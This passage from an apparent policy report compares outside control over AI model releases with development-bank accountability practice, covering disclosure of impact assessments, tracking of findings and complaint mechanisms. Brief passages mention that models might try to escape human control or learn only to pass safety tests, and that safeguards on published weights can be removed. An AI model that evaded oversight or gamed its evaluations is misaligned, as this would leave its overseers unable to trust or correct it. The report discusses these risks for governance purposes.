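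### Who outside the company can stop a release

The European Commission has the strongest formal power. *Article 93* of the AI Act allows it to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can carry out such evaluations with independent experts, and a regulation adopted in 2026 sets out how. Developers may have to let the evaluators query the model or read its source code.

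These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that they apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with US$20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be US$600 million.

The European Commission's AI Office describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", and the Commission reserves stronger measures for cases where talks are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission can make them legally binding. This is the closest AI equivalent to a loan condition. For example, a developer could promise not to release a feature publicly until an outside test is complete. Once the Commission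 made that promise binding, the developer could not drop it by publishing a new framework.

The Commission's power is limited because developers do not need its approval before they release a model. Unless a company has told it a good deal in advance, the Commission will usually be dealing with a model that people already use. It is then in the same position as the bank after the fourth payment, although it has more leverage because it can threaten a fine of 3%. It can also keep a model off only the European market.

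The US government has less formal power over releases. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, should assess the evaluations. With or without that change, the scheme is voluntary, like the White House accord on auditors. An alarming result would give the government an early warning and a strong argument against release, but no right under the order to block it.

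California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to US$1 million for each violation of them. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Vague frameworks are hard to violate, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can imitate the bank's staged payments by widening access in steps. It might start with its own staff, then add a few hundred vetted customers, then all paying customers, and finally everyone. Each step produces evidence about real use that no test could supply, and the developer can attach conditions to the next one. The developer can also go back a step, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers.

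Withdrawing a model becomes harder with time, much as pulling out of a loan does for a bank. Withdrawal is embarrassing when the model has 500 customers, but at 50 million it means lost revenue, broken products and perhaps a hospital whose software stops working. The developer can still technically withdraw the model but becomes less willing to, so it should have to meet the hardest conditions before the big expansions.

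Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, ends the power to enforce conditions on its use. Anyone can then copy the model, run it in private and remove its safeguards with further training. A bank that has paid out a whole loan can still demand the money back, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of computers. The Commission could order the developer to take down the official copy, but that would have little effect on people who already had one.

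There are still good reasons to publish weights. Independent researchers can study the model without asking its developer for access, which embedded evaluators still have to do. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and no developer can switch it off or raise the price. These benefits should usually justify publishing the weights of a model that could do little serious harm even without safeguards.

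For a more capable model, publishing the weights should come last and require the strictest test, because it can't be undone. Testers should assume that a skilled person will remove every safeguard, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. The developer could also offer the model on its own servers for six months first, and publish the weights only if nothing serious turns up. This would delay some of the benefits, and six months is a long time in AI, but a developer that waits can still publish later.

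### Should developers keep the final decision?

The best argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they know their models and can act fast. A regulator that had to write to OpenAI, wait for an answer and appoint experts would have taken much longer to pause the work on Astra. A mistaken refusal can also harm people, for instance by delaying a model that would have found security flaws in a bank's software. And a government with the power to block dangerous models could also use that power to block models whose answers are politically inconvenient. The American order illustrates this risk because one official both sets a secret standard and applies it.

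However, the developer receives most of the profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Its managers may be sincere when they write their framework and still find reasons to depart from it when a competitor is about to launch. Chad's government also made a firm commitment at the start, but the evaluators found that its assurances stopped being effective once the oil money began to arrive. Knowing the model well does not solve this problem, because the people who know it best are also under the most pressure.

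A developer should always be free to hold back or withdraw a model without anyone's permission. It could also release a model on its own authority once the model has met every condition set in advance. It would need an outside body's approval only to release a model with a condition unmet. That body might be a regulator or, for now, a panel that the developer appoints for a fixed term and cannot dismiss. The body would have a few days to agree or refuse, and the developer would wait for its answer before releasing the model.

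Most releases would then go ahead as fast as they do today, and the outsider would need to understand one failed condition instead of the whole model. The arrangement would still depend on who sets the conditions, since a developer that writes its own can make them easy to meet, and on how readily the outsider waives them. The World Bank could have refused when the oil companies asked to stop paying into the London account, but it granted the waiver.

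## Publishing findings and tracking the response

Outsiders can hold a company to a condition only if they know about it and can find out whether the company has met it. In the mining example, villagers could complain to the bank that the company had skipped a meeting, but only if somebody had told them the contract required two.

### What a company can publish

A company that promises to "publish the assessment" may mean any of five documents:

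1. The full report, in which readers can check the evidence and the reasoning.
2. A summary. Whoever writes it chooses which findings most people will read about.
3. The company's response, in which it accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives its reasons.
4. An action plan, with an owner and a deadline for each action.
5. Progress reports on what the company has done and whether it worked.

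Each document is hard to use without the others. Readers cannot tell from the response alone what the assessor asked for, or from the report alone what the company did next. Christopher faced the second problem when reviewing mining HRIAs.

Under Principle 21 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company whose operations pose severe risks to human rights should report formally on how it deals with them. According to Götzmann and colleagues, the information must be accessible to its intended audience and sufficient to judge whether the company's response is adequate. It must not endanger the people affected or the company's staff, or breach "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality". A summary that leaves out the recommendations can hardly give readers enough to judge the response.

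Under the same guidance, publishing the final report is part of the assessment. A company may publish a summary or discuss the findings in private meetings instead only if full disclosure would do harm, and only while it works towards publishing everything. Nestlé first released combined findings from seven countries, then moved towards full publication in 2018 by agreeing to publish a full report on labour rights in its Indonesian palm oil supply chain.

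Delaying publication can also be useful if the delay has an end. NomoGaia, an American nonprofit that assesses companies on its own initiative, held back its 2011–2012 study of Tullow Oil's operations in Uganda to give the company time to deal with the risks and report back. It released the original findings with a follow-up in 2014, and Tullow could not have stopped publication by doing nothing.

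### Reasons for withholding

Companies usually give one of four reasons for keeping findings back.

| Reason | What it can justify leaving out | What the company should still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' safety | Names, and details that would identify someone | What happened, and what the company will do about it |
| Trade secrets | Designs and methods that a competitor could use | Harms and test results |
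| Security | Working attack methods, and flaws that nobody has fixed yet | How serious the problem is, and when the company will fix it |
| Legal liability | Lawyers' advice about the findings | The findings |

Participants' safety is the strongest reason to withhold details. Deleting names is not always enough, because a job title may identify a village's only midwife. Götzmann and colleagues advise assessors to judge the danger themselves even when participants have agreed to publication. If an account of a beating by company guards would identify the woman who reported it, the assessor can combine it with similar accounts from other villages, so that the company can still publish findings about its guards' general conduct without exposing her.

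A company that cites trade secrets should be able to explain how a competitor would use the information. A chemical process or a training method may qualify as a trade secret, but a model's failure in a test is only embarrassing. Some readers can also receive more detail than others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company under assessment and the body that supervises the evaluators should both get the full report. A business that uses the developer's model would learn how the model performs in that business's setting, but not the developer's secrets.

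Security matters more for AI than for mining, because a precise account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone else build one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that developers share such details with government institutes that can check them. The public would still learn at least whether the model had reached a threshold. The paper also recommends reporting results with and without safeguards. Without both, readers cannot tell whether a model is incapable of something dangerous or only refuses to do it, and a refusal offers no protection if someone gets around it.

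Principle 21 does not list liability as an exception. Lawyers reasonably worry that a claimant will quote the report in court. But the claimant may be owed compensation, and a company that hides the evidence protects itself at her expense. The best argument against publishing is that companies facing lawsuits will commission fewer or vaguer assessments. A company can reduce the legal risk by stating that publication is not an admission of fault, which leaves the court to decide what the facts mean.

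Readers should be able to see where a report leaves something out, whatever the reason. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's Frontier Risk Report omitted some supporting context without marking each omission. A reader who finds an argument thin cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or somebody removed it. They also warn about exit clauses, which let a developer withhold adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. The developer could still take credit for inviting the evaluators.

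### Meta's India assessment

In 2019 several civil society groups criticised the way Facebook handled hate speech in India, its largest market by number of users. Late that year the company, now called Meta, commissioned an HRIA from the American law firm Foley Hoag. Between March 2020 and June 2021, Foley Hoag interviewed 40 academics, journalists and members of civil society groups, and surveyed more than 2,000 people.

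The most sensitive question was whether Facebook favoured India's ruling party. Ankhi Das, Facebook's most senior executive in India, resigned in October 2020. As TIME recounts, the Wall Street Journal had reported that she intervened to stop Facebook from removing accounts of the party's members, some of whom had called for violence against Muslims.

At the start of 2022, Meta had still published nothing from its human rights impact assessment on India. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) mentions civil society groups' concerns that the company was narrowing the report by raising technical objections and demanding more data. A client can have good reasons to question a draft, so such objections do not prove interference. In January, more than 20 rights groups wrote to Meta's head of human rights to ask for the whole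 report.

In July, Meta released its own four-page summary in its first annual human rights report. It then told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish more, according to the group's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022).

Meta wrote that Foley Hoag had noted the "potential" for its platforms to be connected to risks "caused by third parties", including incitement to violence. Meta listed the subjects of the recommendations, such as content moderation and changes to products, but not the recommendations themselves. It said that the assessors had heard several allegations of bias towards the ruling party but "did not assess or reach conclusions" about them. Meta did not explain why they had left this out.

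The summary also described Meta's work in India. The company had reviewers for 21 Indian languages, had begun monthly reports on the content it removed there, and planned to expand a programme that directs people who search for hateful terms to other resources. Human Rights Watch's complaint that Meta had made no commitments in response to the assessment is slightly too harsh, because Meta did announce some plans. But Meta added that these plans did not mean it accepted any of Foley Hoag's findings, and readers cannot match any of its actions to a recommendation because they cannot see the recommendations.

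Meta said it published the short version for security reasons. It cited the part of Principle 21 about risks to affected people and staff, and said it had followed human rights experts' guidance. A spokesperson later told TIME that Meta weighed publication against "legitimate security concerns" and did not agree with every finding.

Publication may have put people in danger, since those who accuse a governing party of encouraging violence can face retaliation, and Meta had employees in India. But Foley Hoag had kept the interviewees anonymous, even from Meta, and a recommendation to hire more moderators, for example, seems unlikely to put one of them at risk. *Meta*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, accepts that security can justify removing specific details but argues that Meta should have published the rest.

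Meta's treatment of its other assessments also weakens the security argument. It published the Myanmar assessment in full, and did the same with one on encrypted messages three months before the India summary. For Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia, it released executive summaries, the recommendations and its responses. In its report on the Philippines, Meta said it would carry out 24 of the 40 recommendations and part of another seven, and was still considering the other nine. Meta has not publicly argued that India was more dangerous than all of these places, though it might have been.

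The secrecy also affected the people Foley Hoag had interviewed. One of them, the legal scholar Ritumbra Manuvie, told TIME that she and others had described how Facebook gave momentum to groups that hunted down interfaith couples. The summary does not mention this, and Manuvie could not tell whether Foley Hoag had left it out of the report or Meta had left it out of the summary.

ARTICLE 19 suggests two remedies that would require little of a company. Organisations that contribute to an assessment should be able to review all its findings, including any that must stay confidential. The company should also publish the terms of the assessor's contract, especially who has the authority to release the report. Interviewees could then find out beforehand whether the company can suppress what they say.

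### Four visits to a uranium mine

Even a complete report goes out of date. In 2009, NomoGaia published an HRIA of Paladin Energy's Kayelekera uranium mine in northern Malawi, and it sent assessors back in 2010, 2013 and 2015. Paladin did not commission, direct or pay for the monitoring, so NomoGaia was free to publish, but Paladin had no obligation to respond.

*Kayelekera HRIA Monitoring Summary* (Salcito and Wielga, 2015) describes the fourth assessment. Salcito and Wielga interviewed the mine's managers and guards, the local chief, teachers, health workers, shopkeepers and women fetching water. They then rated the mine's effect on 16 rights, compared with life before mining, using a colour scale from red (severe harm) to blue (significant improvement). Grey and black marked effects they could not predict or did not know. Because NomoGaia used the same list of rights each time, readers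 can follow a single right, such as education, through all four assessments.

By the last visit, the price of uranium had collapsed after the nuclear accident at Fukushima, from US$70 a pound in 2011 to about US$36 in 2015. Paladin had stopped production in February 2014 but kept the mine ready to reopen. Its workforce had fallen from over 1,000 to just over 200, and many small businesses nearby had closed.

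Some of the harms eased as the mine shrank. Job seekers had crowded into Kayelekera when the mine opened, and as people left, there was less pressure on classrooms, housing and sanitation. The number of bars fell from nine to three, though some men who had started drinking when they had wages went into debt to keep drinking. Paladin no longer had any income in Malawi, but it still paid five of the ten teachers at the main primary school and had begun to build a clinic. Salcito and Wielga credited the mine's community development team with much of the good the mine did, and did not claim that their own assessments had caused it.

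In every assessment since 2009, NomoGaia had advised Paladin to publish its environmental data, but Paladin did not. The company had an elaborate monitoring programme and sent the results to the government, as its permit required, but the government did not publish them either. After six years, Salcito and Wielga wrote that Paladin had become complicit in the government's secrecy. One resident asked them, "We can't see uranium—how do I know what it does?"

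The data would have revealed at least one problem. In May 2012 CRIIRAD, a French group that monitors radioactivity, tested the Champhanji stream below the mine's pit. It measured uranium radioactivity of 65 becquerels per litre, about 46 times the level of 1.4 in the dry season before the mine opened. CRIIRAD acknowledged that it had taken too few samples to draw specific conclusions about the mine's effects. Mine staff told the NomoGaia assessors that they had also found in 2012 that mining had affected the stream, and that they had diverted it into a lined pond at the mine. Paladin did not announce the problem or the diversion.

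This secrecy hurt the company too. Newspapers were reporting poisoned fish and widespread disease, for which Salcito and Wielga found no evidence. Most of CRIIRAD's other measurements, including those from nearby rivers and the wells Paladin had drilled, were consistent with the company's claim that the water was safe. Paladin could have used its own figures to answer the rumours, but people who knew it was hiding its data had little reason to believe its assurances. The secrecy also made the assessors' work harder. They called press claims that the area was contaminated "baseless", yet confirmed a few pages later that mining had degraded the stream.

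A single assessment in 2009 could have predicted that newcomers would crowd the school, but it would have missed the shutdown, the contamination of the stream and the six years in which Paladin ignored the same recommendation. It might also have treated the crowding as permanent. *Assessing corporate project impacts in changeable contexts* (2014), a journal article based on the work at Kayelekera, observes that assessments of large infrastructure projects rarely continue after construction, and argues that repeating them also helps separate a company's effects from other changes in the country.

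That separation is only partly possible. People in the regional town of Karonga blamed the mine's closure for the bad economy there, but Malawi was also suffering from a corruption scandal, floods and then drought, and Salcito and Wielga lacked the data to settle the question. Their own report also soon needed an update, because by the time they finished it, the mine's community development team had been told to leave, and Salcito and Wielga did not know whether anyone would take over its work.

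### What readers can learn from AI test reports

AI developers publish more about their tests than mining companies do about their HRIAs. Some promise in their safety frameworks to publish results, which is easier than promising to delay a model. In Stelling and colleagues' comparison, Anthropic's framework scored 77% for transparency about test results and 34% overall.

But a long system card can still leave out what readers need. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, and scored each component from zero (no information) to two (comprehensive). The reports scored fairly well for describing what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25, but only three of the 20 gave details of how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. The reports also rarely explained when the results would become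 obsolete. The study assessed only the reports, so a badly documented evaluation may still have been done well.

Developers also tend to report test results without the argument that connects them to safety. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 review of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the models often seemed to do well on tests of dangerous abilities, but the companies concluded that the models were safe enough, usually without explaining why.

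Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the missing reasoning matters especially for the risk that people lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well may have learned only how to pass the test. An auditor's confirmation that a company followed its procedure is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. If the evidence is public, other researchers can at least look for mistakes in it and develop better tests.

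### Do developers act on outside findings?

The most thorough attempt to answer this question is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them.

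They then classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that the evaluators had test results or other data about an identifiable model or developer, and that the problem could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the criteria that Casper and his co-authors had set in advance for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the study found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did not do much better. The study documents some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

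Developers did not necessarily ignore the 86% of serious warnings that the study counted as unanswered. Suppose an evaluator publishes a way round a model's safeguards in March, and the developer blocks it in April but mentions only "safety improvements" in its release notes. The finding counts as unanswered because the developer did not attribute the change to it. The same happens if the company had already found the flaw itself, or withdrew the model for another reason. A company that publicly shows a finding to be mistaken has given a good answer, but the finding still counts as unanswered because the company has not described a mitigation. For findings published in August 2026, developers had less than four months to respond before the study came out.

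Developers could therefore, in principle, have acted on anywhere from 14% to 100% of these findings. The lower figure is based on 25 documented measures, which may or may not have worked. The study also covers only published evaluations. Developers may respond more readily to problems that evaluators report privately before a release, when changes are easier to make, or less readily, because there is no public scrutiny.

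Researchers could narrow that range without the companies' help by repeating the tests behind the 154 findings on the models people use today. If most of the problems are gone, developers have probably been fixing them quietly. If the same attacks still work, developers have not fixed the problems those attacks exposed.

Still, developers are largely responsible for the lack of evidence. They know what they changed and why, and adding a line to credit the evaluator would take an employee a few minutes. Under Principle 21, a company facing severe risks should give outsiders enough information to judge its response. A company that says nothing doesn't meet that standard, even if its engineers fixed the problem immediately. Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend adopting those industries' formal procedures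 for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up.

### An invented register of findings

A public register is the simplest way to publish findings and track the response. Each finding gets a permanent number, and the organisation records how severe the finding is, whether the organisation accepts it, who will act and by when, and what an outsider found on checking. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the last steps for AI, in which the company documents its corrections and its reasons, and the evaluators then retest the system where people use it.

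The invented register below is set a year after an assessor made 20 findings about the welfare office's screening system. It leaves out the owners and deadlines to save space.

| No. | Finding | Severity | Accepted? | Completed, according to the office? | Assessor's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any employee can look up a hidden address | High | Yes | No | – |
| 2 | The system proposes refusing people with no fixed address | High | Yes | No | – |
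| 3 | Nobody can pause the system during a fault | High | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| 4 | Appeals take 45 days, without payment | High | No | No | – |
| 5 | Errors are more common for foreign names | Medium | Yes | No | – |
| 6 | Refusal letters give no reasons | Medium | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| 7 | Caseworkers get two minutes to review a refusal | Medium | No | No | – |
| 8 | The form does not work on old phones | Medium | Yes | Yes | Failed |
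| 9 | Deaf claimants cannot use the helpline | Medium | Yes | No | – |
| 10 | The supplier keeps claimants' data too long | Medium | Yes | No | – |
| 11 | The privacy notice has the wrong date | Low | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| 12 | A translated page has spelling mistakes | Low | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| 13 | Training records are incomplete | Low | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| 14 | The logo covers part of the help button | Low | Yes | Yes | Passed |
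| 15 | Confirmation emails arrive an hour late | Low | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| 16 | The staff manual has no index | Low | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| 17 | The help page has broken links | Low | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| 18 | Test files have confusing names | Low | Yes | No | – |
| 19 | The managers' dashboard is a day behind | Low | Yes | No | – |
| 20 | The website lists an old press contact | Low | Yes | No | – |

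The office could truthfully announce that it has accepted 18 of the 20 findings (90%). It says it has finished work on 10 (50%), and the assessor has verified that five of the repairs work (25%). The figures look worse when broken down by severity.

| Severity | Findings | Accepted | Completed | Independently verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| Medium | 6 | 5 (83%) | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) |
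| Low | 10 | 10 (100%) | 7 (70%) | 4 (40%) |
| All | 20 | 18 (90%) | 10 (50%) | 5 (25%) |

After a year, the office has corrected the date on its privacy notice, but any employee can still find a woman who is hiding from a violent partner. The only fix it reported for a severe problem was a switch to pause the system, and when the assessor tried it on a Sunday, nobody on duty had the password.

Meta's published counts are mostly of commitments. Its report lists 45 recommendations from the assessment of encrypted messages, and Meta committed to carry out 34 of them, or 76%. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show how many were carried out. Counts of finished work can also mislead if they treat all items as equal, as the disputed tally of recommendations at Marlin's closure did.

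The office could also make its record look better by changing the denominator. It could say that it has completed 56% of the findings it accepted (10 of 18), or that 71% of the repairs the assessor checked had passed (5 of 7). Both figures are correct, but they leave out findings that would lower the percentage. It is safer to divide by all 20 findings every time and to list the rejected ones with the office's reasons. A rejection may be justified. For instance, the office cannot shorten an appeals timetable set by law, though it could offer emergency payments in the meantime.

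The register can list every finding without publishing sensitive details. If describing finding 1 would show an abuser where to look, the office can leave the description blank and still publish the finding's number, severity and deadline. The register never needs to name participants.

An assessor could also inflate the results by filling the list with trivial findings that the office will readily fix, which is another reason to report the severe ones separately. A new version of the software can bring back an old fault, so the office should reopen every completed item that an update could affect and keep it open until somebody has tested it again.

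## Complaints and remedy after a project or system is running

An assessment is a forecast, and when it is wrong, the people affected are often the first to find out. Suppose the assessor of the welfare office's screening system expected 4,000 wrongful refusals a year, but there are actually 10,000. The office may not notice, because each refusal looks justified in its records, and each refused claimant sees only one case. If claimants can complain to somebody who reads all the complaints, that person could spot the pattern within weeks. Otherwise the office may not learn of the error until the next assessment or until a journalist reports it.

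Complainants also seek help for a particular person, which a new assessment does not provide. Development banks have more than thirty years of experience with such complaints.

### How a bank's complaints office works

In 1993, communities that World Bank projects had displaced won the first such office, the Inspection Panel. Other banks followed. These offices, called independent accountability mechanisms, are separate from the staff who run projects. The IFC's is the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which also handled the complaint about the Marlin mine. Procedures differ, but a complaint usually goes through five stages:

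1. **Eligibility.** The office checks that the bank finances the project and that the complaint is about harm to people or the environment.
2. **Mediation or investigation.** Staff ask whether both sides want to negotiate. If they don't, the office can investigate.
3. **Findings.** Mediators try to reach an agreement. Investigators report on whether the bank followed its own policies.
4. **Management's plan.** The bank's managers respond to the findings with a list of actions.
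5. **Monitoring.** Somebody checks whether the bank and its client did what they promised.

The investigators examine the bank's conduct, even when a company built the dam or power plant. CAO describes itself as neither a court of appeal nor a legal enforcement mechanism (CAO, 2013). A family can therefore suffer harm and get nothing because the bank followed its rules. Even when the bank broke its rules, it may respond only by training its staff.

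### Where complaints are lost

The largest study of complaint results is Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?*, published in 2025. It covers all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms through 2022 and includes 45 interviews about 25 of them. Only 15% of closed complaints led to an identifiable commitment, meaning an explicit promise by the bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent something. Only 10% led to at least one that the bank or its client reportedly completed.

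Accountability Counsel helps communities bring these complaints, so it has a stake in the subject, but it publishes its data. An earlier summary of the research, *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?*, gives a count for each stage. The last two columns of the table give possible explanations for each drop.

| Stage reached | Complaints | Lost since the last stage | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
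|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, for any reason | 1,897 | – | – | – |
| Eligible | 710 | 1,187 | The bank never financed the project | Staff applied the rules too strictly |
| Report or agreement | 495 | 215 | The two sides settled informally | The complainants gave up or received threats |
| Commitment | 260 | 235 | Investigators found no breach | The bank did not act on the findings |
| Remedial action | 155 | 105 | Work was still under way | The bank or its client broke the promise |

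About two thirds of the losses occur at the first stage. Some of those rejections are correct, such as when an office turns away a complaint about another bank's road or sends a dispute over a lost contract to the contracts department. A rejected complaint may also have led the company to fix the problem as soon as it heard about it. The Inspection Panel is as likely to close a complaint outside its formal process as within it, and the study does not count remedies that people obtained that way.

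Other rejections are harder to defend. Accountability Counsel considers some eligibility criteria spurious or inconsistent. *Eligibility Bottlenecks and the Story of a Complaint* (2021), a newsletter from its complaints database, Accountability Console, noted that most complaints end early, many for unknown reasons. If an office does not publish its reasons, outsiders cannot tell correct rejections from mistaken ones. An office could give a reason for every rejection and have an outsider re-examine 50 randomly chosen rejections each year.

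It makes more sense to judge mechanisms by the complaints they accept, but the figures for these differ. The full report gives the share of eligible complaints with a completed commitment as 31% in its summary and 43% in its main text, and the counts in the table imply 22%. The totals differ partly because they do not all include the same complaints. On any of these figures, most eligible complaints ended with no completed commitment on record.

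Missing records explain some of that. The European Investment Bank's office publishes so little about outcomes that the researchers left it out of much of their analysis. At the other offices, more than 80% of the complaints that completed mediation or investigation produced at least one commitment.

### What complainants get

The study tracked 1,758 commitments, of which banks and their clients had completed about half. The most common kind of completed commitment was a change to a bank's own procedures, with 109 of them. Another 35 were for cash payments, eight for land and four for apologies. Changes to procedures may protect other communities later, which some complainants said they wanted, but they do not compensate people who have already lost land.

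Mediation produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash, while investigations produced 169 of the 176 promises to change bank procedures. Companies may agree to negotiate mainly when they are already willing to pay, so these figures do not prove that a villager should always choose mediation.

Remedial actions are often recorded as completed only because the bank's managers reported them so. A World Bank geothermal project in Kenya moved Maasai families off their land, and the Inspection Panel confirmed several failings in the resettlement. The Panel had no power to monitor the Bank's plan to correct them, so the Bank's managers assessed their own work. They later reported that they had carried out every action in the plan, and highlighted five additional houses for families the original plan had left out. Residents told the researchers that 14 families had needed houses.

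Complainants also need help to get through the process. Only 290 of 2,147 closed complaints had confirmed support from a civil society organisation, but supported complaints accounted for 42% of those that won a commitment. This implies a success rate of about 41% with confirmed support and 9% without it. Part of the gap must come from organisations choosing strong cases, but villagers also described practical obstacles that an organisation can remove, such as reports available only in English and meetings in hotels they could not reach.

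Complaining can also be dangerous. Interviewees mentioned retaliation, violence or threats in 84% of the 25 complaints. That figure can't be generalised to all complaints, because the researchers picked ones that seemed to have turned out well and reached most of the people through organisations that supported them. The bank can act against intimidation. At the Bujagali dam in Uganda, it stopped at once after the World Bank sent its client a strongly worded letter.

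### The power plant at Mundra

In April 2008 the IFC committed US$450 million to a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat. A subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power was building it at an estimated cost of US$4.14 billion. The plant would take in seawater for cooling and discharge warmer water near two fishing harbours, where families from the Wagher community, a Muslim minority, lived in tents for eight or nine months a year.

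The company's social assessment focused on three villages that would lose land. The fishing families had their permanent homes elsewhere, some about 60 kilometres away, so a study of landowners could easily overlook them. Fishers had asked about their livelihoods at a public meeting in 2006, where a company representative denied that the plant would affect fishing. At one harbour with about 50 families, the assessment recorded a single two-hour meeting with seven people. Nobody collected baseline data on the families who lived there for the season.

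The IFC paid them little attention because an early marine study had predicted limited effects and the company had promised to assess the discharge channel once it had chosen a location. But a further marine assessment came out in February 2009, two months after the IFC's first payment, and the action plan in the loan contract was two pages long.

An association of fishworkers complained to CAO in June 2011. After mediators had visited twice, the complainants asked for an investigation, which CAO finished in August 2013, five months after the plant had reached full power. CAO acknowledged much diligent work by the IFC and the company, but found that the IFC's review had not matched the risks and that the assessments had not adequately considered the fishing families. It did not prove how much the plant had reduced anyone's catch, but concluded that, without a baseline, neither the IFC nor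 the company was in a strong position to refute the fishers' claims. A missing baseline had also made it hard for assessors at Marlin to establish harm, but CAO treated the one in this case as a failure by the lender.

The IFC responded in November 2013 with a plan made up mostly of studies of fish, air quality, health and livelihoods. The company was to reduce any harm they found. CAO judged the response insufficient in 2015 and again in 2017, and said its findings required a rapid approach that involved the fishers and aimed expressly at remedy. The company upgraded its coal conveyor and drew up a livelihood plan for 24 fishers who work on foot. It had also promised to study the combined effects of Mundra's industries as part of an expansion of the plant, but the expansion never happened, and CAO found no evidence of the study.

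In September 2018 the company repaid the loan early, and the IFC took no further action on the findings. As with Chad's oil revenue, the lender lost its influence once the loan was repaid. Five years earlier the fishing community had demanded that the IFC withdraw its money, and one representative refused to accept anything less, according to Down To Earth's *IFC erred in funding Tata Mundra power project*. The demand was understandable, but the plant could run without the IFC, and the fishers lost the only institution that had agreed to answer them.

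### Seven years in the US courts

Fishers and farmers had meanwhile sued the IFC in Washington in 2015, arguing that it had negligently paid out the loan without making sure that the plant met its environmental conditions. EarthRights International's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al v. IFC*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, presents the case as a challenge to the IFC's claim that nobody could sue it. The lower courts accepted that claim, but in February 2019 the Supreme Court rejected it by seven votes to one, ruling that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*).

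Foreign governments can sometimes be sued over their commercial activities in the United States, so the case depended on where the wrong had occurred. The plaintiffs pointed to the IFC's decisions in Washington. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that the core of the complaint was how a plant in India was built and run, and upheld the dismissal. In 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. After seven years of litigation, no court had decided whether the IFC had been negligent.

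The lawsuit also delayed the complaint. CAO had drafted its third monitoring report by early 2019, but chose not to publish it during the litigation. The report probably would not have changed the result, because the courts dismissed the case over immunity without considering what the IFC had done wrong, although the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian group that supports the fishers, argues that it could have been crucial evidence. CAO's decision kept an official finding from the fishers for six years, three of them after the case had ended.

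CAO staff returned in March 2025, having not received the Indian government's permission to visit in 2017 or 2018. CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) records that residents described smaller catches, salty water, dust and skin rashes. CAO thought most of these problems probably came from the combined effects of the area's industries, which include a large port and a second coal plant. It attributed others, such as heavy erosion near the discharge channel, to the IFC's project. The most important repair it identified was a cooling system that reuses its water. The company could have considered that design before construction, when it would have been far easier to adopt.

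CAO then closed the case, fourteen years after the complaint, and called the process unsatisfactory for the complainants. The Asian Development Bank, which had also lent to the plant, had found similar failings through its own complaints office, whose last report, in 2018, said significant gaps remained there too. Investigators had correctly identified the main failings in 2013, but nobody still had to pay for repairs after the loan ended. The IFC could have required the company to put money for remedy into a separate account before the first loan payment and leave it there until the complaint was settled.

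### The World Bank merges its complaints offices

On 8 June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge CAO, the Inspection Panel and the Bank's dispute resolution service into one mechanism. According to the World Bank's *Move Creates One Integrated WBG Independent Accountability Mechanism* (2026), the merger is meant to simplify the process for complainants and reduce fragmentation. The new office will mediate, investigate and advise, and its head will report directly to the boards. The Bank says existing cases will continue, and promises "non-regression", meaning the new rules should not be weaker than the old ones.

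The Bank has a point about simplicity, since a villager should not have to know which arm of the World Bank Group financed a road before complaining about it. But *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* quotes Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, who pointed out that the task force advising the boards had found the existing offices were generally working well. She asked whether a merger would improve the results.

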